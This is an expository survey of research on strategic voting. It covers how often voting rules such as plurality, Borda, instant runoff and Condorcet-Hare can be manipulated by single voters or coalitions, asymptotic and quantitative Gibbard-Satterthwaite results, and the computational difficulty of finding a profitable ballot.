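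Figures for a single small electorate can mislead, because the index fluctuates as voters are added. In *Manipulability of Aggregation Procedures for the Case of Large Numbers of Voters*, Ivanov (2023) simulated a million random profiles for each electorate size and tried every possible misreport by every voter. With three candidates, the index for Nanson's and Black's rules alternates as the number of voters switches between odd and even. The index for plurality repeats a pattern every three voters, and the index for instant runoff does so every six. Ties again make a big difference. With 18 voters, the index for instant runoff is 12% or 23%, depending on the voters' attitude to risk.

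Both irregularities fade as the electorate grows, and the rules settle into a stable order. Above 74 voters, Nanson has the lowest index of the nine rules Ivanov tested, regardless of how voters compare ties. For cautious voters, the average index is 1.4 times Nanson's under instant runoff, 1.45 times under Black, 1.6 times under Coombs, 2.2 times under Borda, 3.7 times under antiplurality and 3.8 times under plurality. Borda looked worse than plurality with three or four voters and ties broken alphabetically, but in these larger electorates its index is well below plurality's.

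### Why the index falls as the electorate grows

A single voter can change the result only if it is close, and under impartial culture close results become rarer as the number of voters, n, grows. In a plurality election with three candidates, each voter is equally likely to add one vote to A's lead over B, take one away or leave it unchanged. These contributions largely cancel, so the range of likely leads widens in proportion to √n. One voter can still shift the lead by only one vote or so, so her chance of changing the result falls as 1/√n, halving when the number of voters quadruples.

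With 10,000 voters, A's lead over B has a standard deviation of √(2 × 10,000/3), or about 82 votes. By the normal approximation, each value of the lead near zero has a probability of about 0.49%. If C is last and ties are broken alphabetically, two of these values make the profile manipulable. If A and B tie, A wins, and a C supporter who prefers B to A can elect B by voting for B. If B leads by one vote, a C supporter who prefers A to B can vote for A and create a tie, which A wins. An electorate this large almost certainly contains both kinds of C supporter. The two values have a combined probability of 0.98%, and C is last in about half of those cases, which gives 0.49%. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs of candidates, so the index is about 3 × 0.49%, or 1.5%. With a million voters it is 0.15%.

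Ivanov's simulations agree with this. He leaves ties unbroken, so a one-vote lead in either direction counts as well as an exact tie. Counting three margins instead of two raises the estimate for 10,000 voters to 2.2%, which his ratios also imply. For instant runoff, he found an index of about 2.6% with 990 voters and 0.8% with 9,990, close to the fall by a factor of √10 expected from the argument.

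The same calculation explains why plurality falls behind Borda. When Borda awards 2, 1 and 0 points, the difference between two candidates' totals has a standard deviation of √(2n), which is √3 times that of the plurality lead. Under either rule, a voter who wants to reverse the order of the two leaders can move the difference by only one point, since she already ranks the candidate she is helping above the other. Close finishes are therefore about 1.7 times as common under plurality, and Ivanov's ratios for the two rules differ by almost exactly that factor.

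In *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, Pritchard and Slinko calculated the average winning margin. For plurality with three candidates and n voters, it approaches 0.49√n, which is about 49 votes with 10,000 voters and 490 with a million.

*The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules* (Baharad and Neeman, 2002) proves that the manipulable share falls as 1/√n for every rule that gives points for positions. The proof allows neighbours to have similar preferences if the similarity fades quickly with distance and each voter, considered alone, is equally likely to have any ranking. For Borda, the paper also calculates how often the gap between a given pair of candidates is small enough for one voter to close. With three candidates, this happens 22.5% of the time when there are six other voters and 7.9% when there are 50. *On Asymptotic Strategy-Proofness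 of Classical Social Choice Rules* (Slinko, 2000) extends the 1/√n upper bound to all the classical rules. *On asymptotic strategy-proofness of the plurality and the run-off rules* (Slinko, 2002) shows that under plurality the manipulable share also falls no faster than 1/√n.

The manipulable share doesn't decline under every rule. Baharad and Neeman describe a rule for three candidates and an odd number of voters that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, it elects *a* if an even number of voters put *a* first, and *b* if an odd number do. In a cycle, one voter can flip the result by changing whether she puts *a* first. As the electorate grows, the share of profiles without a Condorcet winner tends to 8.8%, so the manipulable share never falls below roughly that level. The rule is contrived, but it shows that electing Condorcet winners doesn't guarantee a decline, because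 how a rule resolves cycles also matters.

Baharad and Neeman conclude that points rules are safe in large groups if working out how to manipulate takes voters even a small effort. That is reasonable for an electorate of thousands, where a given voter's chance of gaining is tiny. They also suggest that the problem is of secondary importance in relatively small electorates, which is harder to accept. Ivanov's index for instant runoff, one of the less manipulable rules, is still 8% to 10% with 90 voters. Holliday and colleagues point out that manipulation by a single voter matters mainly in committees and boards, where there are few voters and results for the large-electorate limit are a poor guide.

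### Can a better rule make manipulation vanishingly rare?

A decline of 1/√n is slow, but under impartial culture no rule's index can fall exponentially with the number of voters unless the rule is close to trivial. This follows from a series of quantitative versions of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. The original theorem doesn't exclude an exponential decline, such as a halving with each additional voter, in which case manipulable profiles would almost never occur even in a committee of 30.

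Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan published the first of these, for three candidates, in 2008, and Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues published a fuller version, *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, in 2011. They measure a rule's distance from dictatorship by the share of profiles in which its winner would have to change to make it a dictatorship. Its distance from having only two possible winners is the share of profiles in which its least successful candidate wins. In the three-voter plurality example, these distances are 10/27 and 7/27.

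If both distances are at least ε, a random voter in a random profile gains by switching to a random ballot with probability at least Cε⁶/n, where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the rule or the number of voters. If the rule is also neutral, meaning that it treats all candidates alike, the bound improves to C′ε²/n, where C′ is another constant. Friedgut and colleagues say that C′ is reasonable but that their proof gives an extremely small value for C, so the general bound is informative only for very large electorates.

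The proof starts from a rule under which random misreports almost never help. Under such a rule, the choice between A and B can depend only slightly on where voters rank C. Friedgut and colleagues use this to construct a method of ranking the three candidates that orders each pair using only how voters rank that pair. This method seldom produces a cycle. By Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a method of this kind with no cycles must be trivial, and later quantitative versions of the theorem show that one with few cycles must be nearly trivial. The original rule must then be close to a dictatorship or close to having only two possible winners.

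In *The Geometry of Manipulation*, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) proved that, for neutral rules with four or more candidates, the share of manipulable profiles is at least ε²/(10⁴n³q³⁰), where n is the number of voters, q the number of candidates and ε the rule's distance from dictatorship. Their proof treats profiles as points on a map. Neighbouring points differ in one ballot, and each region contains the profiles that elect one candidate. If a rule is far from dictatorship, long borders separate A's region from B's and C's from D's. A path from one border to the other must pass through a place where at least three regions meet, and there the original Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees a manipulable profile.

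Neutrality is a restrictive assumption, because ordinary tie-breaks violate it. With nine voters and three candidates, no rule that always elects one winner can treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, because nothing distinguishes the candidates if three voters rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A and three rank them C, A, B. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the assumption for three or more candidates. For a rule at distance ε from the nearest non-manipulable rule, they proved a minimum share of ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶), where k is the number of candidates.

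These bounds shrink polynomially, so doubling the electorate divides them by a fixed number, such as 8 for a bound that falls as 1/n³. An index that fell exponentially would eventually drop below any such bound, so the index of a rule that stays a fixed distance from trivial cannot fall exponentially. With three candidates and a distance of 1/4, however, Mossel and Rácz's bound is smaller than 1/2ⁿ until the electorate reaches about 1,100 voters, and by then both numbers are below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Mossel and Rácz say they did not try to find the best constants and don't believe their method could give tight ones.

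The lower bounds are therefore compatible with the falling index. Plurality's 1/√n is far above 1/n³ and 1/n⁶⁷, and Isaksson and colleagues cite plurality as proof that a bound must fall as voters are added. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, closed the gap for many common rules, including Borda and instant runoff, by showing that their manipulable share under impartial culture is exactly of the order of 1/√n. But *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) points out that a result of this form cannot be used to compare rules, since it is the same for all of them. The rules differ in their constants, which Ivanov's ratios estimate.

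### Misreporting at random

The theorems also imply that a misreport chosen at random succeeds with more than negligible probability, where "negligible" means falling faster than one over any polynomial. This isn't obvious when there are many candidates, because only one of a voter's millions of insincere rankings might help. Isaksson and colleagues, and later Mossel and Rácz, prove that enough profiles can be manipulated by rearranging just four neighbouring candidates on one ballot. Suppose someone picks a voter at random, then a block of four neighbours on her ballot, then one of the 24 orders for that block. With n voters and k candidates, the chance of finding a successful change is the share of such profiles divided by about 24nk, which is still one over a polynomial.

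In the three-voter plurality election, a random ballot from a random voter is a profitable manipulation with probability 2/81, about 2.5%. It gives her a worse result with probability 26/81, about 32%, mostly because she abandons a favourite who was winning. Voting randomly is therefore a bad strategy, but how often it succeeds is evidence of how hard manipulations are to find. If a random ballot succeeds reasonably often, then a voter who can run the count on trial ballots will reasonably often find a manipulation, which bears on whether computational difficulty can protect a rule.

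Friedgut and colleagues caution that the success rate is an average over voters, so a few voters might have nearly all the opportunities while most have none that they could find. Under plurality with 10,000 voters, only supporters of the last-placed candidate can manipulate, and in each manipulable profile only about half of them want to.

### Beyond impartial culture

Friedgut and colleagues also note that no theorem of this kind can hold for every probability model, because a model could put all its weight on profiles that aren't manipulable. The index can also fall sharply under less extreme models. If each of 10,000 voters independently puts A first with probability 36%, B with 34% and C with 30%, A's expected lead over B is 200 votes, and the plurality index falls from 1.5% to about 0.05%. With 100,000 voters the expected lead is 2,000, more than seven standard deviations, and the index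 is around one in 10¹⁵. A slight difference in popularity that persists as the electorate grows therefore produces the exponential decline that the theorems exclude under impartial culture. In Xia's more general model, where voters can have different probabilities, the chance that a small group can influence the result is zero, exponentially small or only polynomially small, depending on the permitted probabilities.

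Under another common model, impartial anonymous culture, every way of dividing the electorate among the possible rankings is equally likely. Landslides are much more common in this model because the candidates' shares of the vote vary widely however many voters there are. *On Asymptotic Coalitional Strategy-Proofness of Social Choice Rules under the IAC Assumption* (Slinko, 2002) proved that, under this model, the manipulable share for points rules and elimination rules falls at least as fast as 1/n. For plurality with three candidates and alphabetical ties, the index is about 3/n in large electorates. With 10,000 voters that is about 0.03%, nearly 50 times smaller than under impartial culture.

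Aleskerov, Ivanov and colleagues (2015) computed the index under impartial anonymous culture for three candidates and up to 10,000 voters. The values were lower than under impartial culture, but Nanson again did best. Instant runoff was close behind, and plurality did worst.

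## How often could a group of voters gain together?

In a national contest, thousands of people can react to the same poll or follow the same party's advice, so how often a single voter could gain is a poor guide to how tactics might affect the result. Green-Armytage and colleagues therefore measure coalitional manipulation. They count an election as manipulable if the voters who prefer some other candidate to the sincere winner could elect that candidate through some change to their ballots, while everyone else votes sincerely.

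An example from Green-Armytage shows how the rules differ. There are 100 voters. Candidate A is right of centre, B is left of centre, and C is further left.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | A | B | C |
| 24 | B | A | C |
| 24 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | B | A |

Under plurality, A wins with 49 votes, but two of C's supporters can elect B by voting for B. Under Borda, B wins with 148 points to A's 122 and C's 30. A's supporters can elect A by burying B below C, and 26 of them are enough if A wins ties. Under minimax, B wins because it is the Condorcet winner. A's supporters can again elect A by burying B, but at least 48 of the 49 must take part.

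Under instant runoff, C drops out, B beats A by 51 to 49, and no group can get a result it prefers. To change the winner, A's supporters would have to push B into last place. B has 48 first places that they can't change, so A and C would each need at least 48, but only 52 ballots are left.

The measure counts this election as manipulable under plurality, Borda and minimax, whether the plan takes two voters or 48. It also leaves out any response from other voters. Under minimax, C's three supporters could stop the burying from working by putting B first, because B would then beat C by 51 to 49 and be the Condorcet winner again. Under Borda, the same response would still leave B 20 points behind A. The measure doesn't account for the coordination problems described earlier, how much the group's members care about the result, or what happens if the plan goes wrong.

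For such reasons, *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) recommends reading the measure as how often a group would regret voting sincerely, not as a forecast of strategic voting. If a rule is manipulable in 20% of elections, then in those elections some group could study the ballots afterwards and find that, by voting differently, it could have elected someone all its members preferred to the winner.

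### German politicians in threes

Green-Armytage and colleagues applied this test to 54 rules in elections with three candidates. Trying every possible change by every group would take too long, so they wrote algorithms for particular rules or types of rule. Their main data come from the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly survey in which Germans rate politicians. They used 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008, with a median of about 1,000 respondents. They treated every trio of politicians in a survey as one election, with the respondents who rated all three as its voters, and this produced 126,637 elections.

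The ratings also serve as utilities. A rule's efficiency is the share of elections in which sincere voting elects the candidate with the highest total utility.

| Rule | Not manipulable (%) | Efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 100 | 51.8 |
| Condorcet-Hare | 98.0 | 95.2 |
| Instant runoff | 98.0 | 94.5 |
| Nanson | 84.6 | 95.2 |
| Minimax | 84.6 | 95.2 |
| Plurality | 77.5 | 90.3 |
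| Black | 76.9 | 95.2 |
| Approval | 71.9 | 95.4 |
| Normalised range | 70.3 | 95.5 |
| Coombs | 65.7 | 94.9 |
| Borda | 62.3 | 95.4 |
| Antiplurality | 55.1 | 87.7 |
| Range | 18.1 | 100 |

Random dictator elects the top candidate on a randomly chosen ballot. Range voting lets voters score each candidate on a fixed scale and elects the candidate with the highest total. Approval voting allows only scores of one and zero, and a sincere voter here approves of every candidate she likes at least as much as her average for the three. Condorcet-Hare elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the instant runoff winner otherwise.

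Range voting is perfectly efficient by construction, since it adds up the same ratings that define utility. Its very low resistance to manipulation also depends on how a sincere ballot is defined. Someone who sincerely rates three politicians 5, 3 and 2 uses only part of the scale, so she can increase her influence by exaggerating. Normalised range stretches every ballot so that the voter's favourite gets the maximum and her least favourite the minimum. This alone raises the share of non-manipulable elections from 18.1% to 70.3%, but it lowers efficiency to about the level of Borda.

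Groups can manipulate plurality less often than Borda, although plurality's single-voter index under impartial culture is much higher in large electorates. A large group doesn't need a nearly tied result, as a single voter does, so the tactics a rule allows matter more. Voters can manipulate plurality only by compromising, while under Borda they can also gain by burying.

Most rules in the table have an efficiency between 94% and 96%, but their resistance varies widely. Condorcet-Hare is 43 points more efficient than random dictator and only 2 points less resistant. Compared with Condorcet-Hare, approval voting is 0.2 points more efficient but 26 points less resistant, and range voting is 4.8 points more efficient but 80 points less resistant. The efficiency figures also assume that people vote sincerely, which is hardest to believe under the rules where insincere voting most often helps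 them. Green-Armytage and colleagues therefore favour Condorcet-Hare, except where voters can trust one another to be honest, as when friends choose a restaurant.

They repeated the analysis with five other sources. One consisted of 847 elections built from American surveys in presidential election years from 1972 to 2008. The others were impartial culture, impartial anonymous culture, and spatial models with one and eight dimensions, each with 99 voters and 30,000 elections. The resistance scores from the two surveys correlate at 0.99, and the eight-dimensional model and impartial anonymous culture give very similar results. The other two models are outliers. Under impartial culture, many rules are manipulable in nearly every election. In the one-dimensional model, a Condorcet version of antiplurality does better than instant runoff.

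The number of German elections makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because one survey of 21 politicians produces 1,330 three-candidate elections with overlapping candidates. Many of these politicians would also never have run for the same office.

### The case for Condorcet-Hare

Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that adding a Condorcet clause to a rule, so that it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, usually can't make the rule more manipulable. The proof applies to any rule under which a majority that knows the other ballots can elect whomever it likes. Plurality, Borda and instant runoff meet this condition, but antiplurality doesn't. If 40 out of 100 voters put A last, the other 60 can't elect A, because they don't have enough last places to give both B and C at least 40.

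Suppose A wins under such a rule and no group can manipulate the election. Then no majority prefers another candidate B to A, since that majority could have elected B. No one other than A can therefore be the Condorcet winner, so A still wins when the clause is added. B's supporters can't make B the Condorcet winner, because they already rank B above A and are not a majority. Their only other option is to make B win under the original rule, which they cannot do.

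An election is therefore manipulable under any of these rules whenever a majority prefers some other candidate to the sincere winner. All of these rules are manipulable in an election with a majority cycle.

With three candidates, adding the clause to instant runoff does not change its resistance and slightly raises its efficiency. The 100-voter election shows why Condorcet-Hare resists burying when minimax doesn't. If all of A's supporters rank B last, C beats B, B beats A and A beats C. Minimax elects A, who has the narrowest defeat. Condorcet-Hare uses instant runoff, which eliminates C, and B then beats A as before. Burying B helps A only if B also has the fewest first places in the cycle, and A's supporters can't reduce B's first places because they already rank A first.

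With four or more candidates, there are several ways to combine the two rules. Green-Armytage's *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections* compares four of them. The Benham method, for example, keeps removing the candidate with the fewest first-place votes until one of the remaining candidates beats all the others head to head. In simulations with 99 voters, six candidates and a four-dimensional spatial model, Benham was manipulable in 6.5% of elections, compared with 9.1% for instant runoff, 47.8% for minimax, 72.6% for plurality and 90.8% for Borda. These are lower bounds, because the simulations considered only groups whose members all cast the same ballot.

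Losing candidates also have a reason to withdraw in order to help a rival they prefer less often under the hybrids. With nine candidates, at least one loser had such a reason in 15.1% of elections under instant runoff and 1.5% under Benham.

However, the hybrids share instant runoff's defect that a candidate can win by losing support. Suppose 7 voters rank the candidates ABC, 10 rank them BCA, and 6 rank them CAB. C has the fewest first places and drops out, and A beats B by 13 to 10. If two of the B supporters move C above B, A has the fewest first places and drops out instead, and their favourite, B, beats C by 15 to 8.

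On these figures, the case against plurality is much stronger than the case for preferring Condorcet-Hare to instant runoff. Plurality does worse than the other two rules on both resistance and efficiency, while those two perform almost equally well.

### How big an advantage protects the winner?

Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, explains instant runoff's good results with a model called perturbed culture. The candidates are numbered from 1 to m. Each voter independently adopts the ranking 1, 2, ..., m with probability θ, called the concentration of preferences, and otherwise draws a ranking at random from all the possible ones. At θ = 0 the model is impartial culture, and at θ = 1 all voters agree. If θ is above zero and the electorate is large, candidate 1 almost certainly wins under plurality, two-round runoff and instant runoff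 when everyone votes sincerely.

Under plurality, candidate 1 can expect a share θ + (1−θ)/m of the first places. This consists of everyone who adopts the fixed ranking, plus an equal share of the random voters. Now take any rival, c. The only voters who prefer c to candidate 1 are half of the random ones, or (1−θ)/2 of the electorate. The best they can do is all vote for c, which works if

(1−θ)/2 > θ + (1−θ)/m.

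Multiplying both sides by 2m and collecting the terms in θ gives

θ < (m−2)/(3m−2).

With three candidates, the threshold is 1/7. At that concentration, candidate 1 has 3/7 of first places, and 3/7 of voters prefer c.

In a large electorate, the actual shares are almost certain to be close to the expected ones. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the election is manipulable therefore tends exponentially fast to 1 if θ is below the threshold and to 0 if θ is above it. Durand calls this a phase transition, like the sudden loss of magnetism in a metal heated past a certain temperature. Exactly at the threshold, simulations suggest that the probability tends to a value between 0 and 1, but Durand does not prove this.

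Two-round runoff is harder to manipulate because candidate 1 would win any second round she reached. The supporters of c must therefore get both c and another candidate, d, ahead of candidate 1 in the first round. They must supply all of c's votes and most of d's, which lowers the threshold to (m−3)/(5m−3). With three candidates, the threshold is zero.

Under instant runoff, the threshold is zero for any number of candidates. To elect c, the manipulators must get candidate 1 eliminated while c is still in the race. Suppose k candidates, including c, are left in a round. The manipulators all prefer c to candidate 1, so none of their sincere ballots counted for her, and they can't reduce her share of θ + (1−θ)/k by misreporting. This is more than the average share, 1/k, so she can't be last and survives every such round, however the manipulators vote.

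Durand calls a candidate a Super Condorcet Winner if she has more than the average number of first places in every set of candidates that contains her and at least one rival. An ordinary Condorcet winner has to meet this condition only in sets of two. B is a Super Condorcet Winner in the 100-voter election. She has 48 first places when all three candidates are present, where the average is 33.3. She has 51 against A alone and 97 against C alone, where the average is 50. A Super Condorcet Winner always wins under instant runoff and the Condorcet-Hare hybrids, and no group can prevent it.

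### Thresholds for other rules

Durand's follow-up, *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, finds the thresholds for the other standard ranked rules.

To defeat candidate 1 under minimax, supporters of c have to make her lose to some third candidate, e, at least as badly as c loses to her. They can all bury her below e, but the voters who rank her above both c and e will still support her against e. If those voters outnumber the voters who prefer c to candidate 1, the plan fails. The first group's share is θ + (1−θ)/3 and the second's is (1−θ)/2, so the plan fails when θ is above 1/7. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of candidates, because only three are involved. In the 100-voter election, 48 voters rank B above both rivals and 49 prefer A to B, so burying B narrowly works. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Young, three other Condorcet-consistent rules, have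 the same threshold as minimax.

Black's rule has a higher threshold of 1/4. Manipulators only need to create a cycle, because the Borda scores then determine the winner and burying has already lowered candidate 1's score. She is safe if, for any two rivals c and e, more than half of all voters rank her above both. This requires θ + (1−θ)/3 > 1/2, or θ > 1/4. A candidate with this much support is safe under every Condorcet-consistent rule, so no such rule can have a threshold above 1/4.

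Borda's threshold is (m−2)/(m+1), which rises towards 1 as candidates are added. A voter with the fixed ranking gives candidate 1 only one point more than candidate 2, however many candidates there are. A random voter who prefers candidate 2 to candidate 1 places them (m+1)/3 points apart on average when she votes sincerely, but she can widen the gap to m−1 points by ranking candidate 2 first and candidate 1 last. With ten candidates, the gap grows from about 3.7 points to 9.

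The table gives the concentration above which each rule is safe in large electorates, as a percentage.

| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff, Condorcet-Hare hybrids | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-round runoff | 0 | 9.1 | 14.9 |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze, Young | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Nanson | 14.3 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Plurality | 14.3 | 23.1 | 28.6 |
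| Black | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Coombs | 25.0 | 28.6 | 31.0 |
| Borda | 25.0 | 50.0 | 72.7 |
| Antiplurality | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The column for three candidates agrees with the German surveys. Instant runoff resists manipulation in 98% of those elections, the rules with a threshold of 14.3% in 77% to 85%, the rules with a threshold of 25% in 62% to 77%, and antiplurality in 55%. Rules with the same threshold can still differ widely. Black and Borda, for example, are almost 15 percentage points apart.

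### Netflix ratings and political ballots

Durand tested the theory on two collections of real preferences, with 3 to 11 candidates in each profile. The Netflix collection has 11,215 profiles, made by slightly altering 2,243 originals derived from users' ratings. The FairVote collection has 10,044 profiles, made the same way from 162 political elections with 1,560 to 299,107 voters each.

| | Netflix (%) | FairVote (%) |
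|---|---|---|
| Profiles with a Condorcet winner | 99.3 | 99.98 |
| Profiles with a Super Condorcet Winner | 94.1 | 96.2 |
| Profiles in which instant runoff is not manipulable | 95.9 | 96.3 |

A Super Condorcet Winner therefore accounts for about 98% of the Netflix profiles in which instant runoff resists manipulation, and for nearly all such FairVote profiles. Super Condorcet Winners are common because a candidate with even a modest general advantage tends to be above the average in every set.

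The thresholds, which Durand did not fit to the data, also predict how the other rules compare. With five candidates, the predicted order is close to the observed order in both collections. The manipulability rates of minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Young are within half a percentage point of one another. In theory, two-round runoff becomes as manipulable as minimax at nine candidates, and in the Netflix data this happens at seven or eight. Instant runoff's rate stays below 12% for every number of candidates. The predictions are less accurate for Coombs, rules based on last places, and Bucklin, which compares candidates' median positions. Last places don't protect candidate 1 in this model, because random voters put her last as often as they put most of her rivals last.

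Overall, FairVote profiles are much less manipulable than those in the other collection, so the model is better at ordering the rules than at predicting how often a given electorate would be vulnerable to manipulation. The political evidence also comes from only 162 elections, in which many voters ranked only some of the candidates, and Durand completed their ballots at random. Any voter who had already misreported her preferences is counted as sincere.

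### When no ranking has an advantage

At θ = 0, no candidate has a systematic advantage, and under most rules a group of voters can almost always gain by misreporting. Under plurality with three candidates, the winner has about a third of the first places, while about half the voters prefer any given rival to her, so they can almost always replace her by voting together for that rival. Kim and Roush proved in 1996 that the manipulable share tends to 100% under minimax and under every points rule except antiplurality. De Panafieu and colleagues show that the same is true of two-round runoff once there are four candidates. If half the voters prefer a to the winner c, 70% of them can vote for a and 30% for another candidate, b. With four candidates, a then has about 35% of the first places, b has 27.5% and c has 25%, so c misses the runoff and a beats b.

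Instant runoff still offers some protection. De Panafieu and colleagues prove that, as the electorate grows, it becomes almost certain that instant runoff resists manipulation exactly when there is a Super Condorcet Winner. If the winner would get fewer votes than average among some set of candidates, a fairly small group can vote so that only that set remains, then divide its votes among the other candidates so that the winner comes last.

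The chance of a Super Condorcet Winner does not approach zero as voters are added, but it shrinks as candidates are added. At θ = 0, the manipulable share under instant runoff tends to 16.9% with three candidates, 34.7% with four, 49.9% with five and 96.2% with fourteen. With five candidates, in the limit of large electorates, instant runoff is therefore manipulable about half the time at θ = 0 but almost never at any θ above zero.

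In an electorate of realistic size, the change is more gradual. Suppose θ is 1%. In a small local election with 10,000 voters, candidate 1 can expect 5,050 votes against any one rival. That is only one standard deviation above half, so she may well fail to be even an ordinary Condorcet winner. In a national election with a million voters, she can expect 505,000 votes, which is ten standard deviations above half, so the same slight advantage protects her win.

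### Candidates on a line

Perturbed culture favours instant runoff in one respect. Candidate 1 heads the fixed ranking, so she tends to lead both in first places and in head-to-head comparisons. Instant runoff is vulnerable mainly when different candidates lead on these two measures, as can happen when candidates stand along a single political dimension. A centrist may beat every rival head to head but have few first places, because candidates on both sides take the voters nearest to them. If she is eliminated early, the majority who prefer her to the eventual winner could have elected her by compromising.

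In Green-Armytage's simulations with one dimension, instant runoff was manipulable in 14.0% of elections with three candidates and 62.2% with six. Minimax was slightly worse, at 15.2% and 69.4%, and plurality reached 28.2% and 84.4%. The Benham method was manipulable exactly as often as instant runoff. It elects the centrist when everyone votes sincerely, but supporters of a candidate on one side can create a cycle by ranking her insincerely low, and she is then eliminated because she has too few first-place votes. Manipulability fell quickly with more dimensions. Instant runoff was manipulable in 4.5% of three-candidate elections with two dimensions and 2.0% with four.

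Green-Armytage and colleagues consider the one-dimensional model unrealistic for choosing officials, because it implies that only the two outermost candidates are ever anyone's last choice, which isn't true of real rankings. The model is more plausible when the options are amounts of money to spend on a project, and in that setting instant runoff would deserve its reputation for resisting manipulation much less.

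### How many voters does it take?

In all these rates, the group can be as large as its members' preferences permit. Xia instead fixes the maximum number of manipulators, B, in advance. Under impartial culture with n voters, the probability that some group of at most B voters can gain is of the order of B/√n. It levels off once B reaches about √n. Winning margins in this model are typically of the order of √n, so each additional manipulator adds about the same small amount to the chance of overcoming the margin. In an electorate of a million, √n is 1,000, so ten manipulators have a chance of the order of 1%. A thousand have a substantial chance, as do about √n manipulators in any larger electorate.

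Electing the candidate who would have come last is much harder, because she has to overtake everyone. For points rules other than antiplurality, Xia finds that the probability that B manipulators among n voters can do this in an election with m candidates is of the order of (B/√n) raised to the power m−1. With three candidates and ten manipulators in a million voters, that is about one in 10,000.

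As with a single manipulator, the order is the same for all the common rules, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. Once B is well above √n, for example, it implies only that the probability stays above some positive number, which is true of both instant runoff with three candidates, where the limit is 16.9%, and plurality, where it is 100%. Xia also warns that the constant factors the result omits may be exponentially large in the number of candidates.

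The size of the group matters far more when one candidate has a clear lead. In perturbed culture with three candidates, a million voters and θ = 10%, candidate 1 can expect 400,000 votes under plurality and the other two 300,000 each. A concentration of 10% is below plurality's threshold of 1/7, so the election almost certainly counts as manipulable. But candidate 2 can win only if more than 100,000 of the 150,000 voters who rank the candidates 3, 2, 1 abandon their favourite, and the chance that even a thousand manipulators would be enough is practically zero. The coalitional measure counts this election as manipulable just as it does the 100-voter one, where two people changing their votes would have been enough.

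## How hard is it to compute a profitable ballot when every other vote is known?

The frequencies in the last two sections include profiles in which someone could gain by misreporting but would struggle to find a ballot that achieves this. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* that finding such a ballot might take so much computation that a manipulable rule would be safe in practice. They wrote that a good rule should be "easy to use but hard to abuse". To be cautious, they assumed that the manipulator knows every other ballot.

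Computer scientists judge a problem's difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the problem's size. They call a method efficient if the growth is at most polynomial, for example proportional to the cube of the number of candidates. Exponential growth, such as a doubling with each extra candidate, soon makes a method too slow to use. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. Those problems include many in scheduling, packing and logic for which researchers have found no efficient method despite decades of work. If manipulating a voting rule is NP-hard, no known method efficiently finds a successful ballot in every election where one exists.

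### The greedy algorithm

For many familiar rules, Bartholdi and colleagues found that manipulation is easy. The voter chooses a candidate she wants to elect and fills in her ballot from the top:

1. Put the wanted candidate first.
2. Look for a remaining candidate who can take the next place without defeating the wanted candidate.
3. If there is one, put her there and go back to step 2. If there is none, stop, because no ballot will work.

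Suppose five voters have cast these ballots in a Borda election, where the four places are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | A | D |
| 2 | C | B | A | D |
| 3 | B | A | C | D |
| 4 | A | D | B | C |
| 5 | C | D | B | A |

A has 7 points, B has 10, C has 9 and D has 4. A sixth voter's true ranking is A, B, C, D. If she votes sincerely, B wins with 12 points, and A and C have 10 each.

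To elect A, she puts A first, which brings A's total to 10 points. Ties are broken alphabetically, so A wins if nobody else has more than 10. Second place would take B to 12 or C to 11, but D only to 6, so she puts D second. Third place would take B to 11 but C only to 10, so she puts C third. B comes last and stays on 10. With the ballot A, D, C, B, candidates A, B and C tie on 10 points and A wins the tie-break.

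None of the other 23 rankings elects A. The obvious manipulation, moving B to the bottom and leaving the rest in order, produces the ballot A, C, D, B. This elects C with 11 points, and the voter likes C less than B. The greedy algorithm needs at most 6 trial placements with four candidates, or 45 with ten.

The algorithm always finds a successful ballot if one exists. Suppose one exists but the algorithm stops before placing every candidate. Take the unplaced candidate whom the successful ballot ranks highest. In the next free place, she would be above only the other unplaced candidates, all of whom she is also above on the successful ballot. Her score could therefore be no higher than on that ballot, where she didn't defeat the wanted candidate. So the algorithm could have placed her next and should not have stopped.

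This proof works for any rule that elects the candidate with the highest score, provided that a candidate's score depends on whom the voter ranks below her and never falls when the voter ranks more candidates below her. Plurality, Borda and minimax meet these conditions, as does Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by head-to-head wins minus losses.

### Rules that defeat the algorithm

Instant runoff doesn't meet the conditions, because whether a candidate wins can depend on the order in which the others are eliminated. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C, four rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. An eleventh voter, whose true ranking is B, C, A, wants to elect B. If she puts B first, A and C tie for last place, C loses the tie-break, and A beats B six to five. If she puts C first and B second, A is eliminated and B beats C seven to four. The greedy algorithm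 begins by putting B first, so it would wrongly rule out a win for B.

When one algorithm fails, another efficient one might still work. Bartholdi and Orlin (1991), in *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting*, proved that manipulating instant runoff is NP-hard even for a single voter when the number of candidates is unlimited.

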